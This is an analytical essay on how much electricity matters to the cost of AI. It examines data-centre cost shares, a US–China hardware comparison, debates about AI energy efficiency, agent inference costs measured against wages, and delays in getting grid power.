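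If "operating cost" means what the owner pays to keep an existing data centre running, it excludes the purchase of the chips and includes little besides electricity. Rasgon and colleagues say that even the largest data centres reportedly run with 8 to 10 people, whose pay is negligible next to $1.3 billion of electricity. That staffing figure seems very low. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, a newsletter's comparison of data-centre costs, assumes 500 employees for a 400 MW American site, costing about $61 million a year. Even then, electricity costs about $190 million a year, three times as much as the staff.

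For the A800, electricity makes up nearly three-fifths of the running costs and a ninth of the total cost. Both shares are correct, but applying one to the other total gives a wrong answer. This mistake is easier to make because company accounts usually treat depreciation as an operating expense. Rasgon and colleagues call depreciation "the dominant operating cost", and in that sense of the term, the statement from Niu and colleagues would be false.

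The forum estimate holds for a typical American site, where Epoch AI's inputs put electricity at 7% of the cost of computing, but it doesn't hold everywhere. At 15 cents per kWh, electricity's share is above a tenth on the Bernstein figures. A safer rule for new hardware would be that electricity is usually under a tenth of the cost and rarely above a fifth.

Electricity is a smaller share of revenue than of cost, because revenue includes the owner's profit. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) presents the Carnegie Endowment's financial model of a 100 MW site. It finds that electricity generally costs less than 10% of an American AI data centre's revenue, and less than 5% under its main assumptions, which include a price of 7.5 cents per kWh and a four-year life for the chips.

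Which of these totals to use depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to build a data centre should look at the total cost of ownership, of which electricity is a minor part. A company that already owns the chips can't recover most of their price, so it should decide whether to keep running them by comparing their earnings with the running costs, which are mostly electricity. A developer that rents its computing may never receive an electricity bill, because the provider includes electricity in the hourly rate.

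### What would raise electricity's share

Electricity's share of the cost would rise if hardware lasted longer, because the purchase price would be spread over more years. The table shows this share for the $47 billion Vera Rubin site for different hardware lifetimes, assuming that the site runs at full load and that everything is written off over the same period.

| Electricity price per kWh | 4-year life | 6-year life | 10-year life |
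|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cents | 6% | 8% | 13% |
| 15 cents | 10% | 14% | 22% |
| 30 cents | 18% | 25% | 36% |
| 90 cents | 40% | 50% | 63% |

Even at 30 cents and a ten-year life, electricity would cost less than the hardware. Rasgon and colleagues argue that when computing is scarce, it makes sense to run GPUs for as long as possible, even if newer ones are better value. Once a chip is paid off, its owner pays for little besides power. At a site that can't get more power, however, an old GPU may be using electricity that a new one would use far better. The owner might then unplug a working chip because the power supply is limited, not because of the price of power.

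Cheaper chips would also raise electricity's share. Companies that design their own accelerators, as Google does with its TPUs, avoid part of Nvidia's margin. Bernstein estimated in 2025 that racks built around custom chips would save about 19% of a data centre's construction cost. If the same saving applied to the Vera Rubin site, electricity's share would rise from 8% to about 10% at 8 cents per kWh, and from 14% to 17% at 15 cents.

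So far the cost of hardware per gigawatt has risen. Bernstein's estimate went from $35 billion for GB200 systems to $47 billion for Vera Rubin, which lowers electricity's share at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour from 18% to 14%. Operators accept the higher price because the newer racks do much more with the same power. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) report early tests with DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, in which Vera Rubin delivered 5.4 times the performance per megawatt and 5 times the performance per dollar. Because these gains are so similar, the electricity cost and the total cost of a token both fall to about a fifth of their old level, and electricity's share of the total hardly changes.

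Electricity could also become more expensive. In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale prices in a group of mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher than a year earlier, and Ostrovsky cites an independent market monitor's finding that data centres contributed up to a quarter of that increase. Wholesale prices are only part of what a customer pays, but even if the whole electricity bill in Epoch AI's model rose by 76%, the total cost of the site would rise by about 5%, and electricity's share would go from 7% to 12%.

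Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared the cost of higher electricity prices with the lifetime value of an example 100 MW site, which is roughly $10 billion. A 25% price rise costs the owner $110 million, a 50% rise costs $221 million, and a doubling costs $441 million, or a little over 4% of the site's value. A moderate tariff on servers, by comparison, costs $172 million. They also find that the effect of a price rise depends on how profitable the site is. A higher power bill matters little to an owner whose customers pay well for computing, but it could take much of the profit from a site with thin margins. Falling prices for AI services might therefore do more than rising electricity prices to make owners care about energy.

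Electricity's share is harder to measure when operators build their own power plants. On-site generation replaces part of the electricity bill with the cost of turbines and fuel, and the turbines may appear in the accounts as construction. In the Carnegie model's scenario for a site that uses gas turbines until its grid connection arrives, doubling the price of the turbines costs the owner $168 million, while doubling the price of gas costs $20 million. Fuel and electricity bills would not include the larger increase. Epoch AI's 7% figure excludes such plants, so it is probably too low for sites that depend on them. Owners of these sites often pay extra to get power sooner.

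### Cheap power in China, better chips in America

Comparing China with the United States is one way to test how much cheap electricity is worth. ChinaTalk estimated the cost of building a 400 MW data centre in each country and running it for three years. Industrial users pay about 9 cents per kWh in the United States and 6 cents in China, and construction costs about $10 million per megawatt in the United States and $6 million in China.

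The American site in the comparison uses Nvidia's GB200 racks. The Chinese site uses either Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, the best Chinese system when ChinaTalk wrote, or servers with the H200, an older Nvidia chip that the American government had recently allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Computing power here means the speed each system could sustain in training, given how fast its memory delivers data. One petaflop is a million billion calculations a second.

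| 400 MW for three years | US, GB200 | China, CloudMatrix 384 | China, H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Computing hardware | $5.6 billion | $4.2 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Electricity, at 60% average load | $0.57 billion | $0.38 billion | $0.38 billion |
| Computing power, petaflops | 248,000 | 128,000 | 227,000 |
| Petaflops per $1 billion | 24,000 | 18,000 | 14,000 |

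The electricity row and the last row are calculated from ChinaTalk's inputs. ChinaTalk's own rounded figure for the Chinese electricity bill is slightly lower, at about $350 million.

China's cheaper power saves about $190 million over three years, and its cheaper construction saves $1.6 billion. But a Huawei CloudMatrix rack draws about 600 kW, four times as much as an Nvidia GB200 rack, so the site has enough power for only 520 of them, compared with 2,154 of Nvidia's. The Chinese site therefore delivers about half the computing power for the same electricity. Its operator pays a third less per kWh but spends about 30% more on electricity for each unit of computing. To match the Nvidia site's electricity cost per unit of computing, the Chinese price would have to fall to about 4.6 cents per kWh. Even with free electricity, the Chinese site would deliver fewer than 20,000 petaflops per $1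 billion.

These totals depend heavily on the price of hardware, which suppliers rarely publish. ChinaTalk assumes $2.6 million for a GB200 rack, while Bernstein estimated $3.4 million. At the higher price, the American site delivers about 21,000 petaflops per $1 billion, much closer to the Huawei site's 18,000. ChinaTalk also spreads the whole cost of construction over only three years, which favours China because buildings are cheaper there.

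In the H200 column, the Chinese site comes close to the American one in total computing power, but at ChinaTalk's own prices its hardware costs so much more that each dollar buys little more than half as much computing. These figures don't support ChinaTalk's conclusion that the H200 would bring China to a similar amount of computing per dollar.

The comparison is also dated, because it used Nvidia's GB200 systems, and Vera Rubin has since widened Nvidia's lead in performance per megawatt. It also assumes that a Chinese operator can buy enough chips to fill the site. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory for its chips as Huawei in 2026, and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data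 centers*.

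## Comparing the electricity bill with the value of the work

An AI system that uses a lot of electricity can still be worth running if its work is worth more than the electricity. An hour of skilled office work costs an employer tens of dollars and a kilowatt-hour costs about ten cents, so an AI system could use hundreds of kilowatt-hours to do the same work before its electricity cost as much. In 2022 and 2023, Jacob Cannell and several readers of *Brain Efficiency* argued about how much energy artificial general intelligence (AGI) could waste and still be worth running. AGI means AI that matches people across intellectual work. No such system existed, so they had to guess how much energy it would use. Measurements of AI agents doing office tasks now make it possible to check some of those guesses.

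### The argument for wasting energy

Cannell argued that the brain is about as energy-efficient as any conventional learning machine can be, and predicted that AI would become more like the brain. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thought the prediction didn't follow, because the builders of AGI would be rich and electricity is cheap, so they would buy what their machine needed. He agreed that a machine a billion times less efficient than the brain would be a problem, but thought one a thousand times less efficient would not be. Cannell had estimated that the GPUs of the time were about a hundred times less efficient.

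Kokotajlo explained why energy efficiency seemed irrelevant by comparing it with "cheese efficiency". Nobody could run an AI that consumed a billion kilograms of cheese a second, so cheese is a limit on AI in principle. But no plausible design comes near that limit, so nobody studies it. Cannell called the analogy nonsensical because a computer needs energy but not cheese. Computers do need energy, but that alone doesn't show that energy limits AI, because an essential input can be so plentiful that it isn't a constraint.

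The first comment under Cannell's post makes a similar case with birds and aeroplanes. Birds fly very efficiently per calorie, but airlines sell speed, and jet fuel is cheap enough that they don't need to match a bird's efficiency. The brain evolved when calories were scarce and cooling was difficult, and a computer in a building with a mains supply faces neither problem. Kokotajlo added that chip designers can give up energy efficiency to make chips faster or cheaper.

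People also use more power than the 20-watt figure suggests. Another reader calculated that American brains use 6.6 GW in total, while the country's food system uses about 500 GW, or 1.5 kilowatts per person. That is 75 times what the brain uses.

In 2023 Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued that if a machine used 1,000 times the brain's power and performed as well as a person, its electricity would still cost well below the local minimum wage, which he gave as $14.25 an hour in Massachusetts. A thousand brains use 20 kW, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kWh. Byrnes had earlier made the same claim for a machine using 10,000 times the brain's power, but conceded a mistake when a reader objected. That machine would use 200 kW, which costs $20 an hour.

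Byrnes made the thousandfold version of the point during a contest for criticisms of Cannell's analysis, and was among the winners. The prize isn't an endorsement of the argument about wages because, according to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), the judge rewarded new technical arguments and gave no weight to general ones about how AI would develop.

### A break-even rule

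The electricity bill uses up the whole value of the work when

power (kW) = value of an hour's work ($) ÷ price of electricity ($ per kWh)

At 10 cents per kWh, an AI doing work worth $50 an hour could draw 500 kW before its electricity cost as much as the work was worth. That is 25,000 times the brain's 20 watts. For work worth $15 an hour, the limit is 150 kW, or 7,500 times the brain's power. Kokotajlo's thousandfold gap is well below both limits.

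But the owner also has to pay for the machine, and a machine that uses more energy usually contains more chips. At Epoch AI's total of $8.5 million a year per megawatt, each kilowatt of computing equipment costs about 97 cents an hour, including electricity. At that rate, $50 an hour pays for about 52 kW, or about 2,600 times the brain's power. This limit is about a tenth of the limit based on electricity alone.

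| Power relative to a 20-watt brain | Power | Electricity per hour | Whole cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 1 kW | $0.10 | $1 |
| 1,000 times | 20 kW | $2 | $19 |
| 10,000 times | 200 kW | $20 | $194 |
| 25,000 times | 500 kW | $50 | $485 |
| 1 million times | 20 MW | $2,000 | $19,400 |
| 1 billion times | 20 GW | $2 million | $19 million |

The top row is Cannell's estimate for one agent. (Cannell described 1 kW as a hundredfold gap, not a fiftyfold one, because he took the brain's power to be 10 watts.)

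Byrnes's machine is in the second row. Its electricity costs far less than the minimum wage, as Byrnes said, but the machine as a whole costs more than the minimum wage. A buyer therefore can't judge from the electricity bill alone whether an inefficient machine is worth running. This doesn't refute Byrnes, who was talking only about electricity and thought that chips would be much harder to get than power.

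The last column assumes that cost rises in proportion to power, as it would for a system that ran more of today's chips. A system that was inefficient because it used old or cheap chips would cost less per kilowatt. The true limit for $50 work is between 2,600 and 25,000 times the brain's power, and probably near the lower end for a system built from new accelerators.

### A billion times the brain's power

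Kokotajlo and Cannell agreed that a billionfold gap would be too much, in Cannell's view because nobody could afford to train such a system. The numbers support their conclusion, although electricity is the easiest part of the cost to cover.

A machine drawing 20 GW all year would use $17.5 billion of electricity at 10 cents per kWh. Its hardware and buildings would cost about $940 billion at the Vera Rubin price of $47 billion per gigawatt. Based on Epoch AI's figure for the whole cost, owning and running the machine would cost about $170 billion a year, nearly ten times the electricity bill.

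Getting the power and the chips would be harder still. The machine would need two-thirds of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, about 71,000 Vera Rubin racks, and the computing capacity of 19 sites like Amazon's at New Carlisle. A company or government with $17.5 billion for electricity couldn't run this machine, because nobody could deliver that much power to that many chips at short notice.

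The machine would also be very poor value if it did the work of only one person. If labor costs $50 an hour, it would have to replace 40,000 people to cover its electricity and about 390,000 to cover its whole cost.

With a millionfold gap, the machine would draw 20 MW, about a fiftieth of New Carlisle's capacity, so a large developer could find the power for it today. It would cost about $19,000 an hour, far too much for office work. But a developer might pay $170 million to run it for a year if it were the first AGI or likely to make a valuable discovery.

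How much inefficiency a buyer can tolerate depends on what the machine is for. An AI workforce's output has to be worth its cost hour by hour, so it can't use more than a few thousand times the brain's power. A single system that somebody badly wants can be far less efficient, and its builder would run short of chips and power before running out of money for electricity. Kokotajlo was mostly thinking of the single system and Cannell of the workforce, which explains much of their disagreement.

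### Competing with people, and with other AI

Cannell conceded that the cost of energy probably wouldn't limit early AGI, at least if it was no smarter than people. But AGI would spread through the economy only if it cost less than the people it replaced, so Cannell thought the cost per agent would determine when it spread.

In a reply under the post, Cannell estimated this cost for an agent using 1 kW. Power and cooling would cost about $2,000 a year, which is on the high side because it implies 23 cents per kWh. Renting the hardware would cost about $5,000 a year on a cheap online marketplace, including power, or $20,000 for the kind of GPUs large companies use. At those prices, Cannell expected the agent to have little or no advantage over people in low-paid robotic work, and perhaps a tenfold advantage over programmers and researchers.

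Kokotajlo agreed that a dim agent costing $20,000 a year would change little, but replied that after a few more years of research, or perhaps much sooner, the same amount would buy an agent smarter than a smart person. Cannell answered that when each level of ability becomes affordable depends on energy efficiency, because computing uses energy.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of computing, so an agent could become much cheaper without using any less energy. In practice, cost and energy efficiency tend to improve together, as they did by similar factors between the GB200 generation and Vera Rubin. A developer who buys the newer racks to save money therefore also gets better energy efficiency.

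Cannell also argued that AGI couldn't compete with people if it were 10,000 times less energy-efficient than they are. This holds when the whole cost is counted. Taking the brain's power as 20 watts, such a machine would draw 200 kW and cost $194 an hour, and even with a 10-watt brain it would cost $97. The claim looks too strict if only electricity is counted, since 200 kW costs $20 an hour.

A better reply, which Cannell made only in passing, is that an inefficient AI also has to compete with more efficient ones. The break-even rule values the work at a human wage, but if a rival agent can do an hour's work for $5, customers will stop paying $50 for it. Counting the whole cost, the tolerable power then drops from 52 kW to about 5 kW. Human wages are a useful yardstick only while people still do most of the work, and users can tolerate less waste as AI becomes more successful.

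A shortage of chips would delay this. Cannell expected that if AGI arrived suddenly, buyers would bid up the price of GPUs until the GPUs' owners captured most of the advantage over human workers. Agents would then stay expensive until chip production caught up with demand, but electricity would be an even smaller share of their cost.

### Robots

The break-even rule doesn't work for a machine that has to carry its own power supply, because battery weight limits it far more than the price of electricity does. A 1 kW computer uses 8 kWh in an eight-hour shift, which costs 80 cents. Storing that much energy takes roughly 40 to 50 kilograms of lithium battery, which a robot has to carry in addition to the battery for its motors.

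Cannell gave self-driving cars as an example, arguing in 2022 that they weren't ready partly because their computers couldn't do the job on about 200 watts. A car is one of the easier cases, with much more power to spare than a walking robot. It needs many kilowatts to move, so a computer drawing a few hundred watts more would reduce its range only slightly.

A robot can also have a data centre do some of its computation over a radio link. Byrnes imagined AI controlling robot bodies this way. It works better for slow decisions, such as planning the order of jobs in a warehouse, than for quick reactions. A robot catching a falling box can't wait for a reply, and the link may fail. Because robots need to do some computation on board, they are the strongest case for Cannell's view that efficiency matters. They also do much of the low-paid work where an expensive agent is least worthwhile.

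### Two forecasts of what inference would cost

Other writers worried less about electricity than about the total cost of running a model. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2022) tried to estimate the cost of replacing a worker with a language model of *X* trillion weights.

Barak assumed a GPU rented for about $1 an hour, the price at the time. In theory, a dollar would pay for 1,000,000/*X* inferences, each producing one token. Published speeds and prices were much worse, so Barak used 10,000/*X* and called that figure optimistic. A person speaks about 200 tokens a minute, or roughly 10,000 an hour, so generating tokens at that rate would cost about *X* dollars an hour.

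That estimate covered only speech. A worker also thinks before speaking, and a reliable system might have to try an answer several times and choose the best. Barak therefore allowed for 100,000 to a million tokens an hour, which raised the hourly cost to between 10*X* and 100*X* dollars for a model with *X* trillion weights. Barak guessed that replacing a worker would take a model with at least 10 to 100 trillion weights. At 10 trillion the cost would be $100 to $1,000 an hour, which Barak considered "already tight", and at 100 trillion it would be too high.

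In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders listed ten conditions that would all have to be met for transformative AGI to arrive by 2043. They estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had been met, and multiplied the ten estimates to get 0.4%. They gave a 16% probability to the condition that the inference needed to match a human worker would cost less than $25 an hour. They gave 46% to a separate condition, a massive increase in the production of chips and power.

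Both forecasts seem to overestimate cost in 2026. Barak's formula gives $100 per million tokens for a model with a trillion weights. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights, but its output tokens cost $12 per million under the $300 daily allowance at Apple. One reason for the difference is that Barak assumed a model would use all its weights for every token, whereas Kimi K2.6 uses only a small fraction of them.

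Barak also made an error in the opposite direction, by underestimating how many tokens an engineer might use. An engineer who uses 25 million tokens in an eight-hour day uses about 3 million an hour, three times Barak's highest figure. The two errors partly cancel, and the engineer's agents cost $37.50 an hour, within the $10 to $100 that the formula gives for a trillion weights. However, that is the heaviest use. Epoch AI estimates that the average Meta employee uses a million tokens a day, which would cost $1.50 an hour at the same price.

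An engineer who spends the full allowance therefore exceeds the limit in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's $25 test, while the average user is far below it. The comparison is loose because these agents assist employees rather than replace them, and a heavy user may run several at once. A test in which agents do whole tasks alone gives a better idea of the cost.

### Dollars per megajoule

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much value AI agents produce per unit of energy. It used 220 tasks from GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI published in 2025 that draws on real professional work. There are five tasks from each of 44 occupations, and the finished product may be a document, spreadsheet, presentation, piece of code, or recording.

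For every task, the researchers had a version made by a human expert without AI and a record of how long the expert took. They valued the task at the expert's hours multiplied by the median hourly wage in that occupation. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then did a blind comparison of the agent's work and the expert's. The researchers credited the agent with the full value of the task if its work won or tied, and with nothing if it lost.

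Zeinali and colleagues counted the computing cost of every attempt, including failed ones, at published rental prices. They also measured the energy used by the servers' processors and memory, including while the agent waited for its tools. They subtracted the computing cost from the value earned and divided by the energy to get the net value per megajoule (MJ). A megajoule is 0.28 kWh, which costs about 2.8 cents at 10 cents per kWh.

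| Model | Energy per task | Electricity per task | Computing cost per agent-hour | Net value per MJ | Net value relative to the price of the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 119 Wh | 1.2 cents | $5.10 | $168 | 6,100 times |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 143 Wh | 1.4 cents | $4.80 | $123 | 4,400 times |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27 Wh | 0.3 cents | $6.70 | $418 | 15,000 times |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38 Wh | 0.4 cents | $5.40 | $276 | 9,900 times |
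| GPT-OSS 20B | 29 Wh | 0.3 cents | $4.40 | $336 | 12,100 times |

The second, third and last columns are conversions of the published figures. The cost per agent-hour is the average computing cost of a task divided by its average length. Anyone can download the weights of all five models, so the researchers could run the models and measure their energy use themselves.

These agents cost between $4 and $7 an hour, well under the $25 an hour that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought unlikely before 2043. If only one hour in three produced usable work, GLM 5.2 would still cost only about $15 per useful hour. The agents can't do everything a person can, so they don't fully meet the 2023 condition. But inference cost is no longer much of an obstacle for the kinds of work in the benchmark.

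Cannell's guess about power has held up fairly well. GLM 5.2 used 119 Wh over 22.7 minutes on an average task, a mean power of about 316 watts, or 16 times what a human brain uses. Including cooling and other unmetered equipment would raise that figure, but probably not above the 1 kW Cannell guessed.

The return on energy varies by occupation. With GLM 5.2, the agent produced the most net value per megajoule on computing and mathematical tasks, such as building features for a website. Architecture and engineering tasks produced about 10% more value each but took more energy, so computing produced 27% more per megajoule. Computing also produced nearly four times as much per megajoule as personal care and service, which includes tasks such as writing travel itineraries. The agent succeeded at more of these service tasks per megajoule, but each success was worth much less.

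The fourfold difference between the best category and personal care and service is small compared with the average value of the work, which is several thousand times the price of the electricity. The best category must produce at least the average of $168 per megajoule, so personal care and service must produce more than $40, around 1,500 times the price of the electricity. Employers would therefore have no reason to keep an agent away from that work to save on power.

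Users also can tell little from prices about how much energy they are using. GLM 5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B cost almost the same per task ($1.92 and $1.98) and took almost the same time, but GPT-OSS 120B used 68% less energy. Electricity made up about 0.6% of GLM 5.2's computing cost. This is a smaller share than at a typical data centre, partly because the researchers used retail rental prices and didn't meter the cooling.

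### How wrong the valuation could be

A median wage is a rough measure of what a piece of work is worth. It leaves out benefits and other costs of employing someone, which makes the estimate too low. But valuing a report at what it costs to have a person write it could make the estimate far too high once agents can produce reports in any quantity. The estimate also depends on an AI judge, and human experts who checked 32 of its decisions on GLM 5.2 agreed with 23.

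The choice of human expert matters more. Zeinali and colleagues repeated the comparison with experts who were allowed to use AI. Those experts worked faster, and GLM 5.2 matched them about half as often as it had matched experts without AI, so its net value per megajoule fell by 70%, to about $50. This is probably the fairer comparison in 2026, because professionals who do such work can usually use AI too. Doubling the energy to allow for cooling and unmetered equipment would lower the figure to $25 per megajoule, which is still 900 times the price of electricity.

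Someone also has to check the agent's work, and the study leaves out that cost. Its figures for value and time saved imply an average wage of roughly $40 an hour. Compared with experts who used AI, GLM 5.2 produced a net value of about $22 per task, so half an hour of checking per task would use up nearly all of it. The electricity for each task costs about as much as one second of the expert's time.

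The study's dollar figures could therefore be badly wrong without changing the conclusion about electricity. If the value of the work fell, the hardware would become unaffordable long before the electricity did. For example, if the market price of these tasks fell by 99% because agents had made them so easy to do, GLM 5.2's average output would be worth 74 cents instead of $74. Running the model would then lose money, because the computing costs $1.92, but the output would still be worth about 60 times the electricity.

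Zeinali and colleagues nevertheless recommend that developers and operators aim for more value per joule. Whether an operator should follow that advice depends on whether it can get more power. Gemma 4 31B produces 2.5 times as much net value per megajoule as GLM 5.2, but only 56% as much per task. An operator with a fixed list of tasks and plenty of electricity should choose GLM 5.2, which produces about $32 more value per task and uses less than a cent of extra electricity.

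Gemma becomes the better choice if the operator has more tasks than its power supply can handle. The operator then earns $418 per megajoule with Gemma and only $168 with GLM 5.2, so the less capable model produces more in total. If the operator also had idle chips, an extra kilowatt-hour would be worth about $1,500 to it, compared with a market price of 10 cents.

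## How long new power takes to get, and what faster power costs

A developer with plenty of money can still wait years for electricity. A large technology company can design and build an American data centre in 18 to 24 months, according to Knowledge Problem's newsletter article *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*. A new high-voltage line routinely takes seven to ten years or more. The time to power, meaning the wait between planning a data centre and having electricity to run it, depends on whether the site needs such a line or other infrastructure that takes longer to build than the data centre.

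### Getting a grid connection

To connect a new site to the grid, a developer applies to the local utility or the regional grid operator. Engineers there simulate power flows at peak demand to check whether the site would overload any lines or equipment. If it would, they estimate the cost of upgrades, and the developer decides whether to continue. The engineers then design the physical connection and quote a price for it. If the developer accepts, it signs an agreement, and the utility starts the upgrades.

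*Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) gives a median of 34 months from requesting a grid connection to signing the agreement, for agreements signed in 2023. Most such figures are for power plants, which wait in a separate queue from data centres but go through similar studies, so the figures are only a rough guide to how long a data centre will wait.

Joining a queue costs little, so developers who don't know where they will get power soonest apply in several places for the same project. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that by mid-2024 the Ohio utility AEP had requests for 35 GW, 68% of them made without control of any land. In October 2025, data centres were asking to connect 143.5 GW to the main Texas grid, where the record demand from all customers is 85.9 GW.

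These speculative projects delay the real ones. When a project drops out, engineers remove the upgrades it would have triggered from their model and may have to restudy projects further back in the queue. One restudy raised the upgrade bill for a 242 MW wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started running. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) adds that technical requirements for large customers are often missing or vary from place to place, so utilities lose time collecting data. Charging developers more would help. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite industry insiders who say that two-thirds of data centres' power requests are withdrawn when developers have to pay.

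An agreement doesn't guarantee a date, because the utility still has to buy equipment. In North America, large transformers, which change electricity from one voltage to another, take more than two years to arrive on average and sometimes five. Before the pandemic, they took one year. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes a common experience among data-centre operators, in which a utility says it can supply, for example, 500 MW in 2027, and later moves the date to 2029 because the transformers and circuit breakers won't arrive sooner. The utility often pays no penalty, even when the developer has committed more than a billion dollars.

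If the region is short of generation, somebody also has to build a power station. The American manufacturer GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW of gas turbines in mid-2026, up from 100 GW three months earlier, and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). The backlog is nearly five years of production at the 24 GW a year the company has promised to reach. Building and testing a large, efficient gas plant takes about two more years once the turbines arrive, so a utility that reserved turbines now might not get electricity from them until 2033.

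Paying more doesn't quickly produce more turbines. GE shipped over 60 GW of them in 2001, but orders then collapsed, and the industry slumped again from 2017 to 2022. Pandey and colleagues think memories of these slumps explain why GE Vernova is adding staff and machinery but no factory space. Four Western firms make most of the turbine blades, which need rare metals and very precise machining. These firms would suffer most if they expanded and demand for AI then fell. For the next few years, a buyer who pays more will mainly get a turbine that someone else would have had.

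Few projects need all of these things, and the waits overlap. A site next to a strong line with spare capacity may need only the studies and a transformer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list typical queues for data centres of one to three years across the United States, three years in California and up to seven in Northern Virginia. The Dutch bank Rabobank gives a national range of three to seven years.

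Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculated that grid-connected AI sites in Epoch AI's database took an average of 25 months from the start of the project to first operation. The wait today is probably longer, because the large sites that opened in 2024 and 2025 had secured their power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush for power. For a new grid-connected site in the United States, they assume 30 months.

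### Demand and supply in late 2026

*A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that the power going to American data centres has grown by 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown by 2%. The difference between these rates overstates the problem because data centres started from a very small base. They took about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so growing by 19% takes about another 1% of grid capacity in a year, half of what the grid adds. If both rates continued until 2030, data centres would take about two-thirds of the new capacity, leaving a third for all other customers.

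Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, at the research firm SemiAnalysis, are more pessimistic. They count only capacity that a grid operator can rely on at peak demand, and expect the country to add barely 15 GW of it a year. They also expect 21 GW of new data centres in 2026 alone. By their estimate, the spare capacity beyond normal safety reserves will run out by 2027.

Kathryn Burke, who works on energy at the insurance firm Marsh, expects around 50 to 60% of data-centre projects to miss their developers' one-to-two-year timelines. Her figure is a judgement, and those timelines were optimistic to begin with, since a typical grid connection takes longer than two years. Besides power, Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, points to shortages of skilled labour as a cause of delay. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think headlines about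 delays are often overblown. Both views can be right, because construction can reach a record level even while half of all projects finish late.

### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW American site worth about $10 billion loses $178 million in value from a three-month delay, $543 million from a one-year delay, and $877 million from an eighteen-month delay.

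Most of this loss comes from receiving the money later. A new site would earn nearly $200 million a month at first, but a delay mostly postpones that income. The model discounts future income at about 6% a year after inflation, so a one-year delay reduces $10 billion of value by 1 − 1/1.06, or 5.7%. That is $566 million, close to the model's result.

Suppose the developer can avoid the delay by paying an extra 5 cents per kWh. A site drawing a constant 100 MW uses 876 million kWh a year, so the premium costs about $44 million a year. The value of avoiding the delay would cover this premium for more than 12 years, or for about 23 years with later payments discounted at 6%.

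The developer may need the expensive power only until its grid connection arrives. If it pays the premium only for the year it gains, it could pay up to 62 cents extra per kWh ($543 million divided by 876 million kWh) before waiting became the better choice. That premium is about eight times the model's assumed grid price of 7.5 cents. Electricity that arrives a year early has a shadow price far above its market price, like the yeast in the bakery example.

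This result depends on computing staying profitable. In the model, 5% more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%. If the same ratio holds for a fall, a drop of about 11% in revenue would reduce the cost of a one-year delay to $441 million, the same as doubling the electricity price for the whole life of the site. With a larger drop, doubling the price would cost more than the delay. A temporary premium is much less risky. Paying 5 cents extra for three years costs $131 million, which would still be worth it to save a year unless revenue fell by nearly half.

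Revenue estimates differ by about a factor of two. In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues estimated an AI cloud company's revenue at $10 to $12 million per megawatt a year, about half of what Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume for a new site. The estimates differ partly because the higher one covers the first months of operation, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect revenue to fall as better chips come out.

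The model leaves out other costs of delay. Chips that have already arrived lose value while they sit in a warehouse. A 100 MW site holds about $1.8 billion of GB200 racks at Bernstein's price, and the racks have an assumed life of four years, so leaving them idle for a year would waste roughly $460 million. A company that develops its own AI models could also fall behind its rivals, a cost that is harder to estimate.

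*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) also finds that the value of speed "overwhelms differences in energy costs" for planned American sites. It estimates the waits for data centres from those for power plants, so its timings are uncertain. It also leaves out the cost of grid upgrades that a large site may trigger. Including that cost would make grid power more expensive and probably strengthen the case for paying more to avoid the queue.

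American grid operators mostly serve applicants in order of arrival and charge them almost nothing for a place in the queue, so a developer willing to pay 62 cents extra can't buy an earlier place. Works in Progress recommends auctioning some of the places. Until grid operators do that, developers will spend the money on ways around the queue.

### Gas turbines and engines on site

The best-known example of on-site generation is Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. When it opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so xAI brought in 422 MW of gas turbines. Many were small enough to travel on ordinary trucks, and xAI rented them to avoid the manufacturers' waiting lists. With the turbines and some truck-mounted gas engines, xAI had a cluster of 100,000 GPUs running within four months.

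Few developers could repeat that. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume 18 months to first operation for a new American site with its own generators, a year less than for a site that waits for a grid connection. They also note that xAI ran turbines before it had formal air permits. Besides carbon dioxide, gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which pollute the local air. Permits are meant to limit the harm to people nearby, so xAI saved time partly by exposing its neighbours to a risk that regulators had not yet approved.

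Permit times vary widely. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its first turbine permit within two weeks of applying, but Pandey and colleagues warn that an air permit can take a year or more even in Texas. xAI put a gigawatt-scale power plant across the state line in Mississippi after Tennessee failed to approve one in time.

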